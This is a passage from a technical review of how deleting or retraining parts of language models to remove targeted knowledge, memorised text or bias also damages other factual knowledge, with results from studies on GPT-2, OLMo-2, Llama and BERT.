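*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. Three attention heads help the model complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model's raw score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John" by 2.57, which makes "Mary" about 13 times as probable. Deleting the three heads changes this gap by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Deleting the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. This task requires copying a name from the text rather than recalling a fact, but Gong and colleagues found signs of similar backups in eight other models.

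Backups can increase collateral damage. If the target knowledge survives the first deletion, a developer may go on deleting, and each extra part removed may have other uses. When Bayazit and colleagues combined masks, they suppressed the target knowledge much further than with a single mask, but also did more damage to the model's knowledge of control facts.

Backups are also hard to spot in advance. Gong and colleagues tried to find the eight known backup heads by deleting each candidate head from the intact model and measuring the effect. This method scored 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then measured how much each head's effect grew once the three main heads were gone, and this method scored 0.94. Someone who picks components only by their effects on the intact model would probably miss the backups.

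Redundancy can protect other knowledge for the same reason it protects the target, but the figure of 1.9 shows how this protection can run out. Two deletions that each look harmless can cause damage together if the second removes what compensated for the first.

Researchers disagree about whether other parts of a model really take over the work of a deleted part. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) deleted single attention heads in several families of models and measured the effects on ordinary text. They found that this self-repair is usually partial and varies greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes it overshoots, making the right word more likely than it was before the deletion.

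Part of the explanation is that a model rescales its final list of numbers to a standard size before making its prediction. Deleting a head usually makes these numbers smaller overall, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a deleted head's direct contribution.

They also found neurons that had been counteracting the deleted head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a word's score, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Deleting the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though nothing has replaced the head.

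Ahmad and colleagues think this explains self-repair in general. They varied the strength of the key neurons' signal in steps and watched 81 later components, chosen because their outputs favour or suppress words for true and false. The components' contribution changed in nearly a straight line, whereas that of a backup that switched on when the signal failed should stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 components, 52 opposed the key neurons' signal, 16 reinforced it, and 13 showed no reliable link. The researchers found the same kind of opposition in seven of the ten heads they could test on GPT-2 small's name task, the task Gong and colleagues used. But *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds several causes. After ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 points of the raw-score lead that the right answer had lost. Weaker opposition and rescaling supplied less than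 half of that, and the remaining parts of the model supplied 0.51 points.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, there may be no dormant backups to find and delete. Whatever survives a deletion would come from parts that were already contributing. Under either account, a developer can delete an important part, see little change and conclude that more must be removed.

### Knowledge that comes back

Further training can restore what a deletion removed. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small models to mark the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked each model's neurons by how differently each one responded to place names and to other words, and deleted the top half.

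In DistilBERT, which has 66 million weights, the F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. After two passes through the training data, the score was back to 0.915. The recovery is not very surprising, because the training data again taught the model to mark place names. But developers who retrain an edited model to repair side effects may also bring back the knowledge they meant to remove, if the data contain it.

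The recovered knowledge also seems to be more mixed up with other knowledge. Lo and colleagues found that it tends to move to neurons that already handled something similar. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded to words such as "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Thoroughbred". After retraining, it still responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", but also to "Damascus", "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Deleting place names a second time could therefore remove more unrelated knowledge, although Lo and colleagues did not test this.

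### Deleting the wrong parts

One result from the same study casts doubt on whether its ranking finds the neurons the model relies on most. In DistilGPT2, deleting the half of the neurons most associated with place names lowered the F1 score from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The scores cover all kinds of names, so they do not show how well the model still recognised places. Even so, deleting the neurons the model relied on most should have lowered the score more than deleting a random half.

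The ranking method came from *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021), in which Antverg and Belinkov had already found a problem with this kind of deletion. They studied where two multilingual models represent grammatical properties such as tense and gender. Their "neurons" are the 768 numbers that represent a word between layers, not feed-forward units. They found that the numbers that best allow a separate program to identify a property are often not the ones the model uses to predict words. Depending on the layer, they could set 200 to 400 of the 768 numbers to zero without changing the output. Deleting more caused errors, but rarely the intended kind, such as the right verb in the wrong tense. Deleting the numbers ranked least relevant first sometimes worked better than starting with the most relevant.

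Shifting the numbers worked better than zeroing them. For gender in Spanish, Antverg and Belinkov shifted 50 of the numbers towards their typical values for the other gender. The model then gave the right word in the wrong gender, as intended, 37% of the time, but it made errors of any kind 49% of the time. The other 12 percentage points were unintended errors, which occurred even with the ranking that was best at finding numbers the model uses. Zeroing the same 50 numbers caused errors only 1% of the time, none of them intended.

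Researchers have had a similar dispute about how models store facts. According to the knowledge-neuron thesis, feed-forward layers work like a memory in which particular neurons store particular facts. Yao and colleagues think this may be an oversimplification, partly because other researchers often find different types of knowledge in the same places. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* raised similar doubts, and *Darkness Visible* found that deleting supposed knowledge neurons usually made the right answer more likely.

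Ahmad and colleagues' experiments show how this can happen in larger models. Many of the components whose outputs clearly relate to truth or falsity either didn't help the intact model reach the right verdict or pushed it toward the wrong one. A developer who deleted such a component to remove the model's ability to judge statements could strengthen that ability instead.

If researchers choose components by their association with the target knowledge and pick the wrong ones, removing them leaves that knowledge in place and damages whatever the components actually did. Trained masks can also have this problem, but they are less prone to it because the search for a mask measures the effect of switching components off.

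### Knowledge that does separate

Some knowledge can be separated fairly cleanly. Elhelo and colleagues did this with masks over whole neurons and heads, and Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, did it with finer units in Google's Gemma 2 2B. They used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 16,384 per layer. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover the individual features that superposition mixes together. Deng and colleagues grouped features in neighbouring layers whose activations rise and fall together, then switched off whole groups. Without the group for China, the model's top answer for China's capital changed from Beijing to Madrid.

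They tested what else was lost, using facts about 10 countries, translations of 11 words and changes to 8 verbs, such as putting them in the past tense. The model got every question right before any removals. The table shows its accuracy afterwards, excluding questions that a removal targeted directly.

| Features removed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
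| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb changes | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The first row is good evidence that removing knowledge doesn't always do wide damage. But in the last row, removing features for verb changes made the model lose more than a quarter of its answers about countries. Deng and colleagues conclude that these features are less specific than the others. The features may take part in steps that many tasks share.

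Even these finer units can mix unrelated concepts. Some groups for the word "beautiful" included features that seemed to be about Scotland. Deng and colleagues also chose the groups partly by hand and left out every feature active on more than 1% of words or word pieces, which excludes the features most likely to serve many purposes. When they switched off such common features in early trials, the model produced incoherent text.

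## How much factual knowledge is lost?

When researchers delete parts of a current model to suppress something specific, the model can lose about 2% to 25% of its correct answers to general-knowledge questions. Much of the difference comes from how they choose the parts. Models seem to lose rare facts the most, and they often get worse at arithmetic too.

### Deleting what few texts need

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the AI interpretability company Goodfire tried to stop OLMo-2 7B from reciting passages of its training text word for word, then tested what else the model had lost (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025).

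The method ranks parts of the feed-forward layers by how much the model's predictions depend on them, averaged over many texts, and deletes the low-ranked parts. Parts that handle grammar rank high because nearly every text depends on them. A part that stores one memorised passage ranks low, even if it matters a lot for that passage, because it hardly affects predictions on other texts.

Suppose that disturbing a part of the model used for grammar adds 2 to the model's error on each of 100 texts, while disturbing a part used for one particular passage adds 50 to the error on one text and nothing on the other 99. The average increases are 2 and 0.5, so the passage part ranks lower, even though disturbing it adds 25 times as much error on its own text. A part used for a fact that only a few texts mention would rank low for much the same reason.

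The parts are patterns spread across a whole table of weights, so they don't correspond to neurons or single weights. The method finds and deletes them in five steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each table of weights W, record the list of numbers going in, a, and the gradient, g, which measures how much the error would change if each number coming out moved slightly.
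2. Find the main patterns in both. Each input pattern vⱼ has a strength μⱼ, its average squared size in a. Each output pattern uᵢ has a strength λᵢ, its average squared size in g. (In mathematical terms, these are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the averages of aaᵀ and ggᵀ.)
3. Rewrite the table as a sum of terms, W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ. Each term responds to one input pattern and produces one output pattern, and Cᵢⱼ sets how strongly.
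4. Give each term the score λᵢμⱼ. The score is high if the input pattern is strong across the texts and the error is sensitive to the output pattern.
5. Keep the terms with the highest scores until they make up 60% of the total score, and set Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest.

The last step masks terms instead of weights. Because the method keeps the highest-scoring terms first, it deletes at least about 40% of the terms. Merullo and colleagues applied it to the incoming weights of the feed-forward networks in three of the model's 32 layers.

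This is a loose form of content-based deletion. The researchers wanted to suppress a particular behaviour, but they didn't specify which passages to remove, and used known memorised passages only to decide which layers to edit and how heavily. The experiment can therefore show that a deletion aimed at one behaviour also removes facts, but not what side effects would follow from deleting the facts on one subject. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) studies a closely related kind of editing and notes that it doesn't support the fine-grained deletion that unlearning requires.

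### What the model kept

The edit stopped most of the recitation. Merullo and colleagues gave the model the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorised and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. It did so for 99.9% of the passages before the edit and 3.4% after. For historical quotations, where it had to supply the last eight tokens, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. They also ran the edited model on standard tests of other abilities.

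| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Questions with a source supplied | 93–99% |
| Logic | 95–106% |

The losses on questions answered from memory are large. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the score fell from 78.0% to 64.8%, so the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers. When the researchers supplied the relevant Wikipedia page, the score fell only from 76.0% to 72.0%. The edited model had mainly lost the ability to recall answers, since it could still understand most of the questions and find the answers in a text.

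Merullo and colleagues count the drop in quotations as a success because they aimed to stop recitation. But for someone who wants accurate quotations, it is a loss of factual knowledge. Given "Double, double toil and trouble" from *Macbeth*, the original model continued with the witches' next line, while the edited model repeated "toil and trouble".

Such a model could appear undamaged because its score on true-or-false expressions, such as "not True and False", rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. But its score on multi-step arithmetic problems fell from 29.2% to 11.6%.

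One of the mathematics questions shows how narrow the damage can be. The models had to find the total number of sheep in Seattle, Charleston and Toulouse, given that Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and the edited model worked out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160, and both wrote the correct sum, 20 + 80 + 160. The original model correctly answered 260, but the edited model answered 220.

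A reader who checks the reasoning but not the addition would accept the wrong answer. Merullo and colleagues don't know why arithmetic is so fragile. The model may have memorised many sums as facts, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that it uses for few other texts. In either case, the relevant terms would rank low.

An average over many subjects can hide much of the loss. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subject areas, the average score fell by only 2.6 points, from 29.9% to 27.3%. Mathematics fell by 7.6 points, business by 5.7 and health by 4.4, while law fell by 1.3 and computer science and psychology rose slightly. Business questions often involve calculation, which may explain part of their drop, but calculation is a less obvious explanation for the drop in health.

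### Rare facts

Merullo and colleagues also tested 26 kinds of factual relation, such as the capital of a country. Overall, the model kept 86% of its original score. But accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities and bands' lead singers changed by a few points at most.

They conclude that facts that appear often in the training text survive better. This fits the method, because a fact that appears in few texts adds little to the averages used to decide what to keep. However, they didn't count how often each fact appears in OLMo-2's training text. Instead, they ordered the relations by a rough proxy for frequency, taken from an earlier model with different training data. Company executives and largest cities also differ in ways other than frequency. For example, executives change every few years, so the training text probably contains conflicting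 answers about them.

The averaging also makes this method especially damaging to rare facts. A method that chooses weights by their effect on a specific target and includes rare facts in its control set might preserve them.

### A learned mask on the same model

Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, a method that other researchers developed to stop recitation. Like the method of Bayazit and colleagues, BalancedSubnet trains a mask over individual weights, in this case so that the model does badly on a set of memorised passages and well on ordinary text. It is much closer than their edit to the deletion that the warning describes, because it starts from examples of what to remove.

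| Measure | Original | Low-ranked terms deleted | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Historical quotations recited | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| TriviaQA | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Judging sentences about sport | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 |

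The learned mask kept nearly all the trivia. It removed almost as much of the recitation it was trained on, but it generalized poorly to the historical quotations, which were not in its training data. It may have done less damage partly because it removed less.

Perplexity was again a poor measure of lost facts. It was slightly higher with the learned mask, even though the other edit made the model lose nine times as many trivia answers.

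But the mask did other kinds of damage. When the edited model met a passage it had memorised, it often wrote the word "measure" over and over. It sometimes did this with ordinary prompts too, completing "The opposite of up is" with "down" and then a string of "measure". On a test of judging whether sentences about sport are plausible, its score fell by 17.6 points. That test requires some knowledge of athletes and their sports, but the model's score for putting words in alphabetical order, which requires no facts, also fell, from 13.6% to 0.4%. Broken output could explain both drops.

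The two edits also affected MMLU-Pro subjects differently. The learned mask lowered the model's score by 5.5 points in history and 0.5 in health, while deleting low-ranked terms lowered it by 1.6 in history and 4.4 in health. Because both edits had the same purpose, it is hard to predict from an edit's purpose which subjects' scores will fall.

### Selective pruning

An earlier method chose neurons by comparing how active they are on two sets of text. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, called it selective pruning and used it to remove whole skills, such as writing computer code. Each neuron n gets a score:

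score(n) = I_target(n) / (I_control(n) + ε)

I(n) is the neuron's average absolute activation on a set of text, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text scores about 6. A neuron that averages 0.9 on both scores about 1, although it is more active on code than the first neuron.

Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the top-scoring 2% of feed-forward neurons, recalculated the scores and repeated the process. They recalculated partly because of the backups that McGrath and colleagues had found. In the 6.7-billion-weight version of Meta's OPT model, accuracy on general text had fallen by 5% when accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%, and by about 20% when accuracy on code had fallen by 80%. At least with this method, removing the last remnants of a skill therefore does more damage to other abilities than removing the first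 part.

They also found that some skills are easier to separate than others. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages did more damage than removing code while keeping general text. In image models, they could remove the ability to recognise birds with fairly little other damage. This suggests that knowledge closely related to what is removed is especially at risk, although a skill like programming is much broader than a set of facts.

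The training method seems to matter too. OPT and two other model families, all trained with dropout, were easier to separate than Pythia, which was trained without it. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected the opposite, because dropout randomly switches off parts of a model during training, which should encourage the model to keep spare copies of what it knows.

Most of these tests measured how well the model predicts the next token, which is a poor measure of factual knowledge. The exception is an experiment in which the researchers removed toxic output from Meta's Llama-2 7B by deleting 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the comparable units in attention heads. Accuracy on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro that covers 57 subjects, fell from 33.6% to 33.0%.

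MMLU questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. Llama-2 started only 8.6 points above that and lost 0.6 of those points after the deletion, or about 7%. This loss is modest, though larger than it looks from the raw scores, and a single run of a single model doesn't establish it firmly. Llama-2 was also a poor choice for measuring lost facts because it started so close to guessing.

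### Pruning to make a model smaller

Factual losses can be much larger when engineers prune a model to make it smaller. In *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, Martra (2025) deleted between 10% and 60% of the feed-forward neurons in two small Llama-3.2 models, with about 1 billion and 3 billion weights. He deleted the neurons with the narrowest range of incoming weights (the gap between the largest and the smallest), regardless of what the neurons did.

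The table gives accuracy for the larger model. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage given to the model, and IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions, such as a limit on length.

| Neurons deleted | MMLU | GSM8K | BoolQ | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 26.8% | 72.9% | 9.4% |
| 10% | 43.3% | 14.2% | 50.5% | 13.1% |
| 20% | 29.1% | 7.3% | 39.7% | 12.2% |
| 30% | 23.1% | 3.6% | 42.7% | 15.3% |

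Martra considers the MMLU score after the 10% deletion acceptable for many applications, since it is 77% of the original. But if guessing earns 25%, the model lost about 41% of its original margin above guessing. After the 30% deletion, it did no better than guessing.

Martra suggests that IFEval scores rose because the deleted neurons mainly stored facts while others handled instructions. This is possible, but the models followed few instructions to begin with because they had not been trained to. When he pruned 40% of the neurons in an instruction-trained version of the smaller model, its IFEval score fell from 36.4% to 14.6%. The rise therefore gives little reason to expect that a pruned chatbot would lose facts but follow instructions better.

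The score on one of the two measures in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, also rose. Martra attributes this mostly to how the measure is calculated. It adds up the probability a model gives to all the true answers, so a damaged model that spreads its probability more evenly can score higher without getting better at telling true from false. The other measure, which counts how often the model gives the single best answer the highest probability, hardly changed.

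As with other pruning for size, these results don't show how much damage removing a few neurons chosen for their content would do, since even the smallest deletion removed a tenth of the neurons in every layer. Deleting 10% of neurons wrecked the smaller model when they were ranked by their weights in any of three other ways, so the amount and pattern of damage depend on how the neurons are chosen and aren't general properties of pruning.

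### Unlearning hazardous science

Further training can remove some hazardous knowledge with only a small average loss of other knowledge. In *SoSBENCH*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,000 requests for dangerous help in six scientific fields and tested many models on them, including two chat models before and after unlearning of hazardous material on biology, chemistry and computer security. The unlearning method, RMU, trains a model to produce scrambled activations on hazardous text and roughly its usual activations on ordinary text.

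MMLU accuracy fell by about one percentage point in both models, from 68.2% to 67.1% in Mixtral, the larger model, and from 58.1% to 57.1% in Zephyr-7B. The share of biology requests that got a harmful answer fell more in Mixtral (from 79.2% to 57.2%) than in Zephyr-7B (from 93.0% to 87.0%). In Mixtral, the share barely changed for chemistry and rose slightly for pharmacology.

Jiang and colleagues describe this as a decline on science-intensive tests, but they give only the overall MMLU score, which also covers subjects such as law and history. If a tenth of the questions accounted for Mixtral's whole 1.1-point drop, accuracy on those questions would have fallen by 11 points. The drop could also be spread evenly across all subjects, which would matter much less. A separate score for ordinary biology would have shown which happened.

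Although RMU deletes no part of the model, the experiment shows that an edit can make a model lose some ordinary knowledge while it still gives most of the dangerous answers.

### Which facts are most exposed?

Rare facts are probably at the greatest risk, though the direct evidence comes from one method that is biased against them. After a deletion, a model could still give the capital of France but no longer name a small company's chief executive. The more reassuring experiments provide little evidence about such losses because they mostly tested common facts. Deng and colleagues asked questions about countries that were easy enough for the model to get every one right at the start, and Elhelo and colleagues' test on the languages of countries also covered fairly well-known facts.

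Arithmetic scores fell most consistently. GSM8K scores dropped by 34% when Merullo and colleagues deleted low-ranked terms, by 10% with the learned mask, and by 47% when Martra deleted a tenth of the neurons in the larger Llama model. These methods have little in common, so deletion in general may easily damage arithmetic. However, GSM8K problems take several steps and one mistake makes the answer wrong, so the test is unusually sensitive to any damage.

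Researchers have less evidence on whether the lost facts tend to be related to what developers were trying to remove. Selective pruning did more damage to the skill being kept when it resembled the skill being removed, so removing gender bias may put facts about gender at greater risk. But the edits against recitation targeted no particular subject and still harmed knowledge of some subjects more than others.

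Results also differ on whether supplying a source protects users. On BoolQ, where both models were given the passage to read, deleting low-ranked terms lowered OLMo-2's score by less than one point, while deleting a tenth of the neurons lowered Llama-3.2's by more than 22. Merullo and colleagues edited three layers near the end of the network, whereas Martra pruned every layer, which may have damaged the model's ability to read as well as its memory. Giving an edited model documents to work from is therefore a reasonable remedy for lost facts only if the deletion has not damaged its ability to read them.

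## Does removing a model's bias also remove true knowledge?

Removing a model's bias can also remove true knowledge. When researchers delete the neurons behind a gender stereotype, the model also gets worse at correctly linking "sister" with "she". The size of the loss depends on the model and on how they switch the neurons off. Ordinary bias tests can miss the loss or even count it as an improvement.

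### Facts and stereotypes about gender

Some English words include gender in their meaning. A sister is female, so "she" is the correct pronoun after "The sister is nice, isn't ...". A nurse can be of any gender, so a model that strongly prefers "she" after "The nurse is nice, isn't ..." is repeating a stereotype. A developer removing gender bias wants to weaken the preference for "she" in the nurse sentence but keep it in the sister sentence.

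In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) tested whether deleting neurons to remove bias can also remove true knowledge. They wrote 91,490 short prompts and used about 7,000 of them on two models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B, an older relative of OLMo-2 7B. In the factual prompts, a pronoun, a name or a word such as "woman" or "sister" determines the gender. In the stereotyped prompts, only a job or a trait hints at it, as in "The gender of the nurturing person is?"

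They first looked for the circuit behind each kind of answer, as Yao and colleagues had done for facts. They paired each prompt with one about the opposite gender, such as "The woman is nice, isn't ..." with "The man is nice, isn't ...". For each connection between the model's parts, they then estimated how much the answer would change if the connection carried the signal from the other prompt:

score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) × average of ∂L/∂zᵥ

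The connection runs from component u to component v. zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the two prompts, L measures the model's answer, and ∂L/∂zᵥ is how much L changes when v's value changes slightly. They averaged ∂L/∂zᵥ over five points between the two prompts. They then added the highest-scoring connections to the circuit, 10,000 at a time, until the circuit alone reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance.

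In Llama, the circuit for stereotyped prompts like "The nurse identifies as ..." reproduced 100% of the model's performance on factual prompts like "She identifies as ...". It did better than the circuit Veloso and Schütze had found for the factual prompts. Circuits for words such as "sister" also did well on stereotyped prompts.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because both tasks end in a choice between "female" and "male", so any circuit that can make this choice has an advantage on both. Like Yao and colleagues' tests, it also doesn't show what the model would lose if the circuit were removed.

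### Deleting the stereotype neurons

Veloso and Schütze therefore deleted neurons too. To measure each neuron's contribution, they raised its activation from zero to its usual value in 20 steps and added up the effect on the probability of the expected answer. They ranked the neurons by their contribution to stereotyped answers, because a developer trying to remove bias would do the same, and set the top 10 or 50 to zero. Fifty neurons are about 0.01% of Llama's roughly 460,000 feed-forward neurons.

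For each prompt, the test compared the expected word (for example, "she") with the word for the opposite gender ("he") and a neutral word ("they"). The table shows how Llama's probability was divided among the three, on average, with 50 neurons deleted.

| Prompts | Expected word | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped, before | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| Stereotyped, after | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
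| Factual, before | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Factual, after | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The stereotyped answer became much less likely, as intended, but so did the correct factual answer. Before the deletion, Llama ranked the correct word first on every factual prompt. Afterwards, it ranked the word for the wrong gender first on 5.5% of them and the neutral word first on another 4.9%.

The deletion is less successful than the first two rows suggest. Nearly all the probability that the stereotyped word lost went to the neutral word, and the opposite gender lost some too. Without the neutral word, the stereotyped gender's share fell only from 70% to 66%, while the correct gender's share on factual prompts fell from 93% to 87%. Llama became more likely to produce the neutral word, but when it produced a gendered word, its output was nearly as stereotyped as before and more often wrong on factual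 prompts.

The percentages also leave out every word other than these three. On factual prompts, the gap between the model's actual probabilities for the male and female words fell from 43.8 to 18.0 points, which suggests that much of the probability moved to other words. Veloso and Schütze found a similar shift in OLMo on stereotyped prompts that called for a pronoun. After they deleted five neurons, the number of personal pronouns among the model's ten most likely next words, counted across prompts, fell from 308 to 130, while plain verbs became more common. Some of the apparent reduction in bias may come from the model getting worse at predicting a pronoun where the sentence needs one.

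### How severe is the damage?

Veloso and Schütze call bias and factual gender "severely entangled". Their other tests support this more strongly than the Llama result does. In those tests, they repeated the deletion with different neurons and tried mean ablation, which sets each neuron to its average activation instead of zero. The table shows the change in the expected word's share, in percentage points.

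| Neurons changed | Stereotyped prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, top 10 set to zero | −4.1 | −1.4 |
| Llama, top 50 set to zero | −20.6 | −11.6 |
| Llama, top 50 set to average | −6.1 | −3.3 |
| OLMo, top 10 set to average | −5.1 | −3.2 |
| OLMo, top 50 set to average | −13.9 | −32.5 |
| Llama, 50 random neurons set to zero | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama, 50 neurons linked only to stereotypes, set to zero | +0.3 | +0.3 |

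Deletion damaged OLMo's factual answers more than twice as much as its stereotyped ones. The share of factual prompts on which the model preferred the right word fell from 99% to 73%, a drop most people would call severe. Llama kept about 90% of its factual answers even after the heaviest deletion, so "severe" is too strong for its damage.

The last row is the best evidence of entanglement. Veloso and Schütze looked for neurons that ranked highly for stereotyped prompts but not for factual ones, and deleting 50 of these left the stereotype unchanged. In Llama, the same neurons therefore seem to produce both the stereotype and the facts, at least when researchers select neurons by this method. One neuron in OLMo's last layer shows how this can happen. It makes "she", "her" and "woman" less likely, and it ranks among the most important neurons for choosing pronouns whether the prompt gives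 an explicit gender, a name, a word such as "sister" or only a stereotype.

The test is small. The published percentages are consistent with 182 factual prompts and 80 stereotyped ones, so the 5.5% is ten prompts. Sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 3% to 10%, and the uncertainty is larger because many prompts share a template. The tests are also only in English and cover a narrow kind of knowledge. They catch plain errors such as calling somebody's sister "he", but they don't test whether the model also forgot other facts, such as which diseases mainly affect women.

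### Why a bias test can count this as success

A typical bias test contains only sentences in which a strong preference for one group would be a stereotype. StereoSet, one of the most common, offers a stereotyped ending, an ending that goes against the stereotype, and an irrelevant one. If a model loses information about gender, its preference for the stereotyped ending weakens and its score improves. The test has no sentences about words like "sister" or "monk", which have gender in their definitions, so it doesn't measure whether the model has lost that knowledge too.

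Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*, give the formula for StereoSet's overall score:

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

LMS is the percentage of items on which the model ranks a sensible ending above the irrelevant one, and SS is the percentage on which it ranks the stereotyped ending above the opposite one. A model that always picks a sensible ending but chooses the gender at random, with equal odds, has an LMS of 100 and an SS of 50. Its combined score is a perfect 100, even though it would call a sister "he" half the time.

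Veloso and Schütze tested their edited Llama on 104 gender items from StereoSet. With 50 neurons deleted, the stereotyped ending's average share fell from 65.3% to 62.6%. The change wasn't statistically significant, but a developer would see a shift in the desired direction and no sign that the model had started to get factual gender wrong.

### Testing what debiasing should keep

Chen and colleagues built a test of whether debiasing a model also removes true knowledge about social groups. They used GPT-4 to write commonsense statements about these groups, such as "mothers give birth" and "Christians celebrate Easter to commemorate the resurrection", and had people check them. The retention score is the percentage of these statements on which the model gives the same answer before and after debiasing.

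They applied it to about a dozen methods, none of which deletes neurons. The table gives some of their results for gender, mostly on BERT, a small model from Google. CDA (counterfactual data augmentation) trains the model on text with the genders swapped. INLP removes information about gender from the numbers that represent a text, and AutoDebias trains the model to respond the same way to different groups. FAST, which Chen and colleagues propose, adds a small feed-forward network to one layer and trains only that network.

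| Model and method | Stereotype score (ideal: 50) | Retention score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 60.3 | 100% |
| BERT, CDA | 59.6 | 75.0% |
| BERT, INLP | 56.7 | 66.7% |
| BERT, AutoDebias | 59.7 | 58.3% |
| BERT, ROME (factual editing) | 60.0 | 97.2% |
| BERT, FAST | 51.2 | 95.8% |
| Llama-2 7B, original | 66.3 | 100% |
| Llama-2 7B, FAST | 55.7 | 78.6% |

Several older methods changed a quarter or more of the answers that should have stayed the same, and some of them barely reduced the bias. ROME preserved nearly all of those answers but removed hardly any bias. FAST did much better on both measures in BERT, but it changed more than a fifth of the answers in Llama-2, so its success on a small model doesn't guarantee the same on a larger one.

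FAST seems to preserve knowledge mainly because its training loss includes two terms that protect it. One keeps the model's predictions on the biased prompts close to the original model's, and the other does the same for plain prompts about the group, such as "Mom is ...". When Chen and colleagues removed both terms, BERT's retention score fell to 52%. Bayazit and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained their masks without the term for control facts.

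The retention score is flawed because it counts any changed answer as a loss, even if the original was wrong. The test also seems to have included only a few dozen statements, since nearly all the scores for BERT are multiples of 1/48.

Choosing which neurons to remove can't settle which statements about group differences count as knowledge a model should keep. Developers have to decide that first, or they can't tell whether losing a statement is an unwanted side effect or the intended result. Statements at issue include that males generally have a higher percentage of muscle mass and that Black patients may respond less to the heart drug bisoprolol. A doctor may want to know about average differences in how drugs work, but a model that applies such an average to every patient is biased.

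### General facts can survive

A different test is much more reassuring about debiasing by training. In *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023) debiased BERT and GPT-2 small using counterfactual data augmentation. For every sentence like "He is a doctor" in a sample of Wikipedia, they added a copy like "She is a doctor". They froze each model's original weights and trained only a small number of added parameters. The most effective kind of addition, an adapter, was less than 0.3% of the model's size.

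The test of general factual recall used LAMA, a collection of facts with a missing word, and counted how often the right word was among the model's ten most likely answers. That rate fell by between 0 and 6.8%, depending on the model, the method and the part of LAMA. With adapters, BERT's stereotype score on StereoSet fell from 60.3 to 56.0.

Chen and colleagues found that training BERT on the same kind of data changed a quarter of its answers about gender. The two studies trained their models differently and measured different things, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, it makes sense that a model would keep facts about capitals and birthplaces but lose facts about gender. Gender words are swapped automatically, so a sentence about a woman giving birth also gets a copy about a man giving birth. Training on both teaches the model that the two are equally likely, which would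 barely affect its score on a general fact test.

These results come from training, so we can't infer from them what deleting a subnetwork would do. But they suggest that a developer who removes bias should test the model on facts about the groups concerned, since it can lose those facts and still score well on general knowledge.

### Racial bias in price advice

Deleting neurons can also remove bias in one situation and leave most of it in another. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) asked the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct what a buyer should offer for a used item, changing only the seller's name. The model suggested lower offers to sellers with names that Americans mostly associate with Black people, such as Jamal Washington, than to sellers with names they associate with white people, such as Hunter Becker.

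They used 64 names and ran every prompt 100 times. They measured the gap as the difference between the two groups' average offers divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much the offers typically vary:

SMD = (average for Black-associated names − average for white-associated names) / standard deviation

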